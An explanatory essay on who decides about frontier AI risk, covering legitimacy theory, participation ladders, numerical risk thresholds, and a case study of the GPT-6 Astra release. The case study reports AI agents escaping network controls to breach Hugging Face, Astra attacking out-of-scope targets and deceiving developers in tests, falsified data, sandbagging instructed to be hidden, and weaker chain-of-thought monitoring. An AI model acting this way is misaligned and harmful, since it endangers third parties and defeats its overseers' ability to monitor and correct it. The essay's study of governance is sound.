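# Legitimacy and participation in decisions about frontier AI risk

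## What is decided about frontier AI risk, and what makes a decision legitimate?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that run on them, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows that year's International AI Safety Report in defining a general-purpose model as one that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and can perform many kinds of task. A few companies, called developers or labs, train frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models carry risks for people who had no part in making them, and somebody has to decide how to measure those risks, how much risk to accept, and when to train, release or stop a model. The debate about legitimacy concerns who has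 a recognised role in those decisions and what could justify that role.

Ziosi and colleagues list very different kinds of harm: economic harms such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, physical harms such as help with chemical or biological weapons, diffuse harms such as manipulation and the erosion of public trust, and violations of rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy. They also discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain or stop an AI system. This risk is hard to estimate because there is little past data. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. Hugging Face was a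 third party to those tests, as nearly everyone whom frontier AI puts at risk is to its development.

### The steps of a risk decision

Standards for managing risk, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, divide the work into stages. Ziosi and colleagues use five: planning, in which an organisation settles the scope of the exercise and the criteria it will apply; identification of what could go wrong; analysis of how likely and how severe the harm would be; evaluation of the result against the criteria; and mitigation, which brings the risk down until it meets them. These stages describe a procedure, and a procedure can run without anyone asking whose it is. For that purpose it helps to recast the stages as questions that some person or body has to answer, and to add one about the aftermath:

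1. Which harms count?
2. How will anyone test for them?
3. How much risk is too much?
4. Should the developer train, release, restrict or stop the model?
5. Who answers for the decision afterwards?

The list of harms depends a good deal on who draws it up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which polls experts in successive rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its panel had 272 members. Of the 211 whose region the study records, 79% came from North America or Europe, three people came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two came from Africa. About two thirds of the panel were men, and nine members worked at a frontier AI company. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, which qualified them to judge the dangers but did not make them representatives of anyone. Risk standards tell organisations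 to identify affected communities and society at large among their stakeholders, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for systematically involving them remain limited or little used.

Even in testing, which seems the most technical step, some harms are left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. Developers mostly test what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that these tests are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, which performance alone does not reveal. It also matters who does the testing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the labs' voluntary safety commitments as circular because the labs define what safety means, check whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results. Outside evaluators also test models, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they can only observe and warn, with no power to stop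 anything.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is different from estimating the risk. An engineer can estimate a one-in-a-million chance of an accident without deciding whether that chance is acceptable. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier developers mostly write their own criteria, usually as capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability that call for extra safeguards or a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed how developers set these limits and found no evidence in one developer's framework that the company had asked the public what level of risk it would accept or sought regulators' views on that question. It gave the company 10% on this item, as partial credit for drawing on research and on information that firms share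 in industry forums.

The most publicized decision about a frontier model is whether to release it, which can involve several choices over time. A developer can release the model gradually, restrict who may use it, hold it back for more safeguards, or recall it. The developer can also use the model internally first. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how labs make these internal decisions, although the most advanced systems often run inside labs before anywhere else. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. If they are right, a body with power only over release may become involved after most of the matter has been settled.

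Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, which a written record of a decision can provide, from accountability, which exists only where an explanation of the decision can lead to correction, repair, institutional change or a penalty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that voluntary commitments provide no forum where labs must justify their safety decisions, but Ziosi and colleagues report that some regulatory frameworks, such as the European Commission's, do require companies to give their reasons for deployment in a model report.

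Different bodies could take each of the five steps. A panel of scientists could name the harms, an outside firm run the tests, a regulator set the limit, a company's board decide on release, and a court settle who pays for an accident. Each might do its part well while nobody had authority over the whole. Rosenbacke and colleagues think something like this is already true of frontier AI, in that different parties have the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them. "Who decides?" is therefore too coarse a question, because a group may have a large part in one step and none in the next.

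### A right to decide and a belief in that right

The word "legitimacy" has two senses that are easy to confuse. The first is that a decision-maker has a right to decide, a claim that rests on moral and political argument. The second, perceived legitimacy, is that people believe the decision-maker has this right, a claim that rests on evidence about what they think and do. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, calls these two perspectives normative and empirical. He developed his account largely by studying the European Union, whose authority over citizens who never elected a European government has troubled theorists for decades.

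He gives a case that shows how the two senses can separate. During the scare over BSE, or mad cow disease, national governments had to slaughter large numbers of healthy cattle under EU rules. Germany committed itself to destroying 400,000. Protesters tried to block the killing, governments called out the police, and two national ministers resigned as voters turned against them. After the protests, and some recovery in the beef market, Germany killed only 80,000 animals. The governments were carrying out binding rules, and much of the public refused to accept what they did. (Legal authority is not quite the same thing as a moral right to decide, so the example is imperfect, but it is hard to find a clean one.)

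People can also believe an institution is legitimate before anyone has made a good argument that it is. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) asks why politicians and publics assumed for decades that European institutions were legitimate, although these did not resemble national democracy at all. His explanation is that European policies did not seem to affect anything people cared about strongly. The question of legitimacy became pressing as the EU moved into employment, security and social policy.

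Two lessons carry over to AI, with some adjustment. First, Scharpf holds that the need for justification rises with what is at stake, so policies that interfere with life, liberty or property need stronger arguments than policies that hurt nobody. Decisions about catastrophic risk clearly need these stronger arguments. Second, Abiri (2026) warns in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis, because working well does not guarantee public recognition.

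Scharpf's account needs adjusting because he was writing about governments, which issue orders and need people to obey them even when the orders are unwelcome and easy to evade. A developer that releases a model exposes people to a risk without ordering them to do anything. Political scientists therefore mostly can't use widespread disobedience as a sign that a developer's legitimacy is failing, which leaves stated opinion and protest. Scharpf distrusts opinion data because what people say in a survey is only loosely connected with what they do.

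### Input, throughput and output

Arguments for a right to decide commonly draw on three sources of legitimacy. *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf, 1999) made two of them, input and output legitimacy, standard in the study of the EU. Scharpf, who first used the distinction in 1970, adapted the terms from systems theory, in which David Easton had described politics as turning demands and support into decisions. A decision has input legitimacy, which corresponds to Abraham Lincoln's government by the people, when it responds to the preferences of the people it binds, for instance through elections or direct participation. It has output legitimacy, Lincoln's government for the people, when it solves those people's problems effectively.

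Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, argues that input and output legitimacy leave out what happens between them. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process itself and which she describes as government *with* the people. The journal version of the paper gives five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness, and openness to consultation with interest groups.

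A release decision shows how input, throughput and output legitimacy differ. Suppose a regulator approves a new model. If the regulator acts under a law that an elected parliament passed, the approval has some input legitimacy. If it publishes its evidence, excludes officials who own shares in the company and replies to objections, the approval gains throughput legitimacy. If the model then does much good and little harm, the approval has output legitimacy, though nobody could have known that when the regulator approved the model.

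None of the three is straightforward. The principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it belongs under input, but Scharpf points out that not every collection of people forms a political community whose members would accept majority rule. He adds that election campaigns are poor settings for an honest search for the truth. Output arguments have long supported independent courts, central banks and regulatory agencies, which protect policy from passing majorities, but taken alone they can lead to rule by experts. They also call for both safeguards against abuse and the ability to act, yet every safeguard adds another actor who can block a decision. Finally, output arguments depend on results that somebody can observe, and for a catastrophe that has never happened there are none until it is too late.

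Scholars disagree about how far strength in one dimension of legitimacy can make up for weakness in another. In his 2003 paper, Scharpf denied that good performance on one could fully make up for a deficit in another within a national democracy. He has since written, in German, that on further reflection he would give output priority, because achieving goals that people cannot reach alone is what justifies having rulers. He acknowledges that some colleagues think even treating output as equal to input falsifies the democratic principle. In another later paper, he also argues that output failures can destroy the possibility of input legitimacy, citing the Weimar Republic as a warning, and that a lack of input legitimacy in the EU may ruin the effectiveness of unaccountable authority. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) considers process indispensable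 but no substitute for input or output.

The categories overlap, as Schmidt admits. A civil society group supplies input when it presses its members' concerns on officials, takes part in throughput when it works inside the decision process, and contributes to output if its recommendation becomes policy. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) nevertheless applies the categories to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, and to the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that connects AI models to outside tools. The protocol's openness to contributions from the wider community may raise input legitimacy, while the foundation's cap on top-tier members and its restricted governing board may lower it. The paper does not assess output legitimacy.

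### Standing, and Arnstein's ladder

Standing is a recognised entitlement to take part in a decision, and it comes in degrees. A person may be entitled to be informed of a decision, to be heard before it, to receive an answer, to vote on it, or to veto it. (Legal standing, the right to bring a case in court, is narrower.) Being heard is very different in practice from receiving an answer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has one scored item for whether public consultation on AI policy or legislation has taken place since 2024, and another for whether officials have published a summary of the comments or explained how they handled them.

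The idea of grading participation owes most to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, where she had watched officials use the word "participation" for almost anything. She defined it as a redistribution of power and arranged eight types of participation as rungs on a ladder. She called the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation, since officials use them to "educate" or "cure" residents. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are forms of tokenism, in which citizens hear, speak and may advise, but the powerful keep the right to decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens real power, ranging from the ability to negotiate to full management of a programme.

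| Standing | What the holder can expect | Nearest rungs on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | To learn of the decision and its grounds | Informing |
| Heard | To put a view to those who decide | Consultation; placation, for advisers with a seat |
| Answered | To learn what became of that view, and why | No rung of its own |
| Voting | To share in making the decision | Placation, if others can easily outvote them; partnership or delegated power, if not |
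| Vetoing | To block the decision | Partnership or delegated power |

The two scales match only loosely because they measure different things. Arnstein graded how far citizens can determine an outcome. Standing describes what someone is entitled to, whether that person is a scientist, a board member or a resident of a poor district. The bottom two rungs of Arnstein's ladder confer no entitlement, so they fall below the scale of standing, and citizen control goes beyond its top. A veto also differs in kind from a vote, because it can stop a model but cannot bring about a better one.

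Formal standing can also give people little influence if they lack information. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents discussed a plan for six small playgrounds, four of them in the white part of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. When black representatives objected, a city official replied with a long technical account of land costs. Most of the residents plainly did not follow it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that a fairer distribution was possible within the budget. In Denver, by contrast, residents were only consulted, yet they changed a decision. Planners had assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead.

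Arnstein meant her ladder to provoke, and she listed its faults herself. Neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the ladder leaves out the main obstacles, including racism and distrust. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply her central complaint to AI companies' own public consultations, in which the company chooses the questions and decides which recommendations are feasible. They cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs tend to seek quick comments on narrow points and seldom involve the public in framing the problem. In the terms used above, people get a hearing late in the process and have no standing on which harms count. Cohen and Suzor propose strengthening people's ability to organise and challenge decisions from outside the forum, a kind of power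 that a scale of entitlements does not measure.

Five kinds of actor have some claim to take part in these decisions. Expert panels are groups of specialists who assess evidence and give advice, such as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that the UN General Assembly established. Safety boards are committees or trusts, within a developer or above it, that are responsible for overseeing its safety decisions. Auditors and other outside evaluators test models or check a company's claims about them. Regulators are public agencies that use powers delegated by a legislature, and their authority generally ends at the border. The public can take part by voting in elections, answering polls, or serving in a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose an assembly's members by lot to mirror the population, and the members hear evidence before making recommendations.

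## Who took part in the decision to release GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems. Less than four weeks before the release, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own safety rules. The company published a good deal about the weeks between that statement and the release, so readers can follow the decision step by step and see who took part.

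### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the later model, describes one of the tests, ExploitGym, in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The models ran with reduced safeguards behind controls that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure on the way to Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was mainly responsible.

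About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past the evaluation.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the evaluation. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using a message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into an account on a service that OpenAI has not named. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the underlying behaviour had emerged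 in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in. The staff on duty made an important decision about a risk to outsiders, and the companies at risk could hardly object because they did not know about it.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. It brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, three of their researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), say they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but it also shows that OpenAI controlled what they could publish. Their report and OpenAI's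 own came out on 26 August. The same day, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

Astra was not part of the incident. The rules for its release came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical capability threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

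On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before it could not rule out Critical capability. It cited its own evaluations and "expert assessments", without naming the experts. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that the company's framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

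On 18 August, OpenAI followed with an announcement about training, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which gave two reasons for concern, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its training systems, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs longer. Those runs were for future versions of Astra and used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large one after putting in place new safety requirements that it had set itself.

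On 1 September, OpenAI judged in a single post that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The first judgement is an estimate of what the model can do, and the evidence for it is quite concrete. In-house experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra built a working attack in 29 hours on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, then needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The second judgement is about whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and OpenAI did not quantify that risk.

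According to the system card, OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient after receiving a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. An internal report on the safeguards informed that recommendation, but OpenAI has published only a summary of the report. The card does not name the people involved or mention the safety committee of OpenAI's board, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether that committee reviewed the launch.

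The leadership also accepted at least one known drawback, which is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, and Astra's reveals less. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case with Sol and fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. It released Astra anyway, because its other tests suggested that the model was more likely to respect restrictions. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it does not state the limit in the card.

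OpenAI told the public about the weaker monitoring in its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, the day the rollout began. Selected organisations got Astra first, and paying users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

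The table sets out who took part at each step. "Not disclosed" means that OpenAI's published account does not settle the point.

| Step (2026) | Who set the rule | Who supplied evidence | Who decided | Who could have vetoed | Who learned of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: the evaluation continues after an alert | Not disclosed | OpenAI's monitoring tool and responders | OpenAI's on-call staff | Not disclosed | The public, from the 26 August report |
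| 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability | OpenAI, in its framework | OpenAI's evaluations and unnamed experts | OpenAI; individuals not disclosed | Not disclosed | The public, a day after the conclusion |
| 18 August: OpenAI announces the training pause | OpenAI | OpenAI's work on the incident and on Astra | OpenAI; individuals not disclosed | Not disclosed | The public, from the announcement |
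| 28 August: a large training run restarts | OpenAI, in new requirements | Not disclosed | OpenAI; individuals not disclosed | Not disclosed | The public, from the 1 September post |
| 1 September: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | OpenAI, in its framework | OpenAI's tests and in-house experts; Irregular, a security company | OpenAI; individuals not disclosed | Not disclosed | The public, the same day |
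| 3 September: the rollout begins | OpenAI, in its framework | OpenAI's safeguards report; outside testers | OpenAI's leadership, on its advisory group's recommendation | OpenAI's leadership; any board veto not disclosed | The public; makers of software in which Astra had found flaws learned of those flaws after the tests |

OpenAI or its staff made the decision in every row, and outsiders mainly supplied evidence. Some outsiders were involved fairly early, at least in biology. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts when it set provisional scores for its new tests of whether a model could help design dangerous pathogens, and it held a two-day workshop on biological threats with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. These people had a real part in the decision because they helped shape what the tests measured, but they were specialists answering questions that OpenAI chose.

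### What the outside testers found

The most awkward results came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI gave Astra hard hacking tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool's responses, so no real system was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside its task. In some cases it wrote malicious code as a contribution to an open-source project, or invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

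OpenAI had based its own test on the Hugging Face incident, with a tempting target in the systems around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI therefore saw no sign of a fault that AISI found in about one run in eight. The scenarios differed a good deal, which may explain the gap. Astra also often said it suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation, sometimes with good reason, and this may have contributed. AISI said the results would be notably weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacked only targets it correctly took to be simulated. AISI was running further experiments when OpenAI released the model.

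AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research inside a simulated AI company and found no sabotage. It cautioned that its tests covered only a small range of bad behaviour and that models may act differently outside a simulation.

AISI's monitoring results broadly agreed with OpenAI's. AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, and that it followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade monitors. AISI did not directly test whether Astra succeeds in evading them, and it made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall. It was also unable to complete its monitoring tests on longer, agent-style tasks.

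Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, 41% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting, and 51% at a higher one, mentioned that the model might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore believes that the low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

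OpenAI's own experts had reached more alarming results than Irregular did, and the company applied the stricter classification, which is some evidence that it did not play down its risks. In Irregular's test on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### Could the findings bind OpenAI?

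According to OpenAI's published account, the testers supplied evidence, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership decided. The card gives no tester a vote or the power to delay a launch, and AISI's status as a government body does not seem to have changed that. The testers were heard, and OpenAI partly answered them by publishing their results next to its own reasons for going ahead.

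Unfinished tests did not delay the release either. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports a similar case from earlier in the year, when AISI could not properly verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. Astra's testing gap concerned monitoring on agent tasks instead, but OpenAI again decided how much outside testing was enough.

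Outsiders may have influenced what OpenAI said about Astra more than whether it released the model. The day after the launch, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that safety experts were worried about how little of its thinking the model revealed. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to state that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. Customers already had the model by then, and OpenAI does not say whether criticism prompted the change.

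### The August delays

Under its own rules, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

The slowdown is good evidence that OpenAI's internal process can slow a model down, and it counts against the view that the process exists only to approve launches. It does not show that anyone else can do so. The slowdown followed OpenAI's own evaluations and assessments by experts it did not name. In AISI's tests, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task, though only in simulation, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards were enough. In both cases, OpenAI decided whether the evidence called for a delay.

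## Can measurement settle how much AI risk is acceptable?

OpenAI's framework set a limit on ability that the company could apply to Astra, based on whether the model could break into well-defended systems without human help. The framework did not set a limit on harm, such as the chance that somebody would use the model to shut down a hospital. Both kinds of limit look like matters for measurement. If measurement could settle them, it would matter little who made the decision, provided that person was competent and honest.

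### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's limit was a capability threshold. A risk threshold instead specifies what probability of a given amount of harm is too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave the first full account of how such thresholds could work. A threshold might prohibit a release that raises the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A company accepts some level of added risk whenever it releases a model, even if nobody has calculated it.

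A risk threshold is attractive mainly because it concerns harm to people outside the company, which is what they care about. It also makes different dangers comparable. A developer that limits biological and cyber abilities separately could unknowingly tolerate ten times as much risk from one as from the other, whereas a limit stated in expected deaths or dollars of damage applies to both. And a company that commits to a number in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

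Nobody can estimate these risks reliably, because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers don't understand well why models fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A strict limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warn that the uncertainty leaves them plenty of room to do so.

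Somebody also has to decide which harms to count before anyone can estimate the risk. Counting only harm that occurs within twelve months would fit the business calendar but leave out a biological weapon that took several years to build. Somebody must also decide whether to count only the harm a model causes directly or to include harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

Capability thresholds avoid many of these problems because a tester can observe whether a model completes a task. But capability is only a proxy for risk. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is more dangerous in a world with more would-be attackers and weaker public health services, even though its test scores would be the same.

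Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A regulator or company would first set a risk threshold, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, which testers would mostly use day to day. Until risk estimates improved, the risk threshold would inform decisions but not determine them. Koessler and colleagues also argued that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the risk threshold, and better incentives, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

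Two years later, much of the first half of that plan had not been carried out. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect the outside conditions that make it more or less likely. Companies also apply thresholds differently. Some stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others require more safeguards at each one. Little research deals explicitly with risk estimates, although there has been some progress. One method breaks an attack into steps, estimates how much AI helps with each, and combines the results. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cybersecurity risk.

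Developers increasingly measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be the world without the model, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline moves. If ten companies one after another add a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each compares itself only with the one before, the total reaches nearly 1 in 1,000 while every comparison shows the same small increase.

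### Who set the limits in other industries

In 1969 the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to determine how safe is safe enough. He used historical statistics to infer which risks society had accepted in return for which benefits, and he separated risks that people choose from risks that others impose on them. This approach, which economists call revealed preference, at least starts from what people have done, but they may have put up with a danger because they did not know about it or could not stop it.

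*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) recounts the risk levels Starr later proposed for nuclear power. The upper bound would be a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, comparable to the risks of everyday life, and designers would aim for about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. But he held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and society's decision-makers should judge whether to accept it.

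Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over the job of deciding how much risk is acceptable. The accusation fits OpenAI's part in the release of Astra better than it fits the outside testers, who only took measurements.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, adopted the best-known numerical goals in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents that Americans generally face. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Both goals limit the plant's risk relative to risks people already face, but neither sets a separate limit on the risk of an accident that kills many people at once.

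The numbers followed a long public process. According to the NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, the commission sponsored two public workshops in 1981, took written comments and held four public meetings in 1982, and then spent two years evaluating the goals. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported the underlying aim as "no significant additional risk to life and health" for individuals. No one can derive the 0.1% threshold for "significant" from reactor physics. Many commenters from the industry preferred 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk. The goals did not have the force of a regulation, though they influenced later regulations.

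The examples in the table come from Koessler and colleagues and from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four older industries.

| Activity | Limit on estimated risk | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing: 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Federal Aviation Administration |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year; large radioactive release: 1 in a million | NRC |
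| French nuclear power | Reactor failure: 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | National nuclear regulator |
| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| British transport of dangerous substances | Accident that kills 1,000 people: unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million | Health and Safety Commission |

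In all of these cases a public body set the limit. Behrens and Özcan find the same arrangement for food and medicines, where government agencies commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers, and the company has to show that its product is safe enough. This weighing is especially clear with medicines, since patients accept side effects from chemotherapy that nobody would accept from a headache pill.

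British regulators leave a wide band between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk. Within it, an operator must reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Engineers call this principle ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Applying it requires a good deal of case-by-case judgement, which the operator does not make alone. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, describes Parliament as defining the public attitude to major industrial hazards, with expert advice and in consultation with those who may benefit or suffer. Parliament then empowers the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to enforce the rules.

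Existing limits on acceptable risk vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Differences in benefits may explain some of this 100,000-fold gap, but surely not all of it. An AI developer or regulator that wanted to copy an existing limit would first have to choose which one.

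### One release, two answers

Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10 expected deaths a year. In the United States, with roughly 340 million people, that would add about 3 in 100 million to each person's yearly risk of death.

Regulators often limit the risk to an individual to 1 in a million a year. The risk from the release is less than a thirtieth of that limit, so it is acceptable by that standard.

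That result depends on spreading the risk evenly over the whole country. If only a city of 5 million people were in danger, each resident would face a risk of 2 in a million, and the release would fail the test. The individual limit also becomes easier to meet as the population grows. Across 340 million people it permits 340 expected deaths a year, so a release with a yearly chance of about 1 in 300 of killing 100,000 people could pass, though few people would probably call it safe.

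Many regulators therefore also limit what they call societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses such a limit in a sketch of how a developer might argue that a model is safe enough. It defines risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The risk from the imagined release is a thousand times that limit. The limit is only an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it.

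The British limit for transporting dangerous substances covers accidents that kill 1,000 people, while the event in the example would kill 100,000. Scaling the limit in proportion gives 1 in a million a year, and the risk from the release is a hundred times higher. But proportional scaling assumes that one disaster that kills 100,000 people is exactly as bad as a hundred disasters that kill 1,000 each.

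Dutch nuclear rules are not based on that assumption. They allow a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, and the allowed chance falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely. For 100,000 deaths, the squared rule sets a limit of 1 in 10 trillion, whereas scaling proportionally from the same starting point would set it at 1 in a billion. With the model unchanged, the release exceeds the proportional limit by a factor of 100,000 and the squared limit by a factor of a billion.

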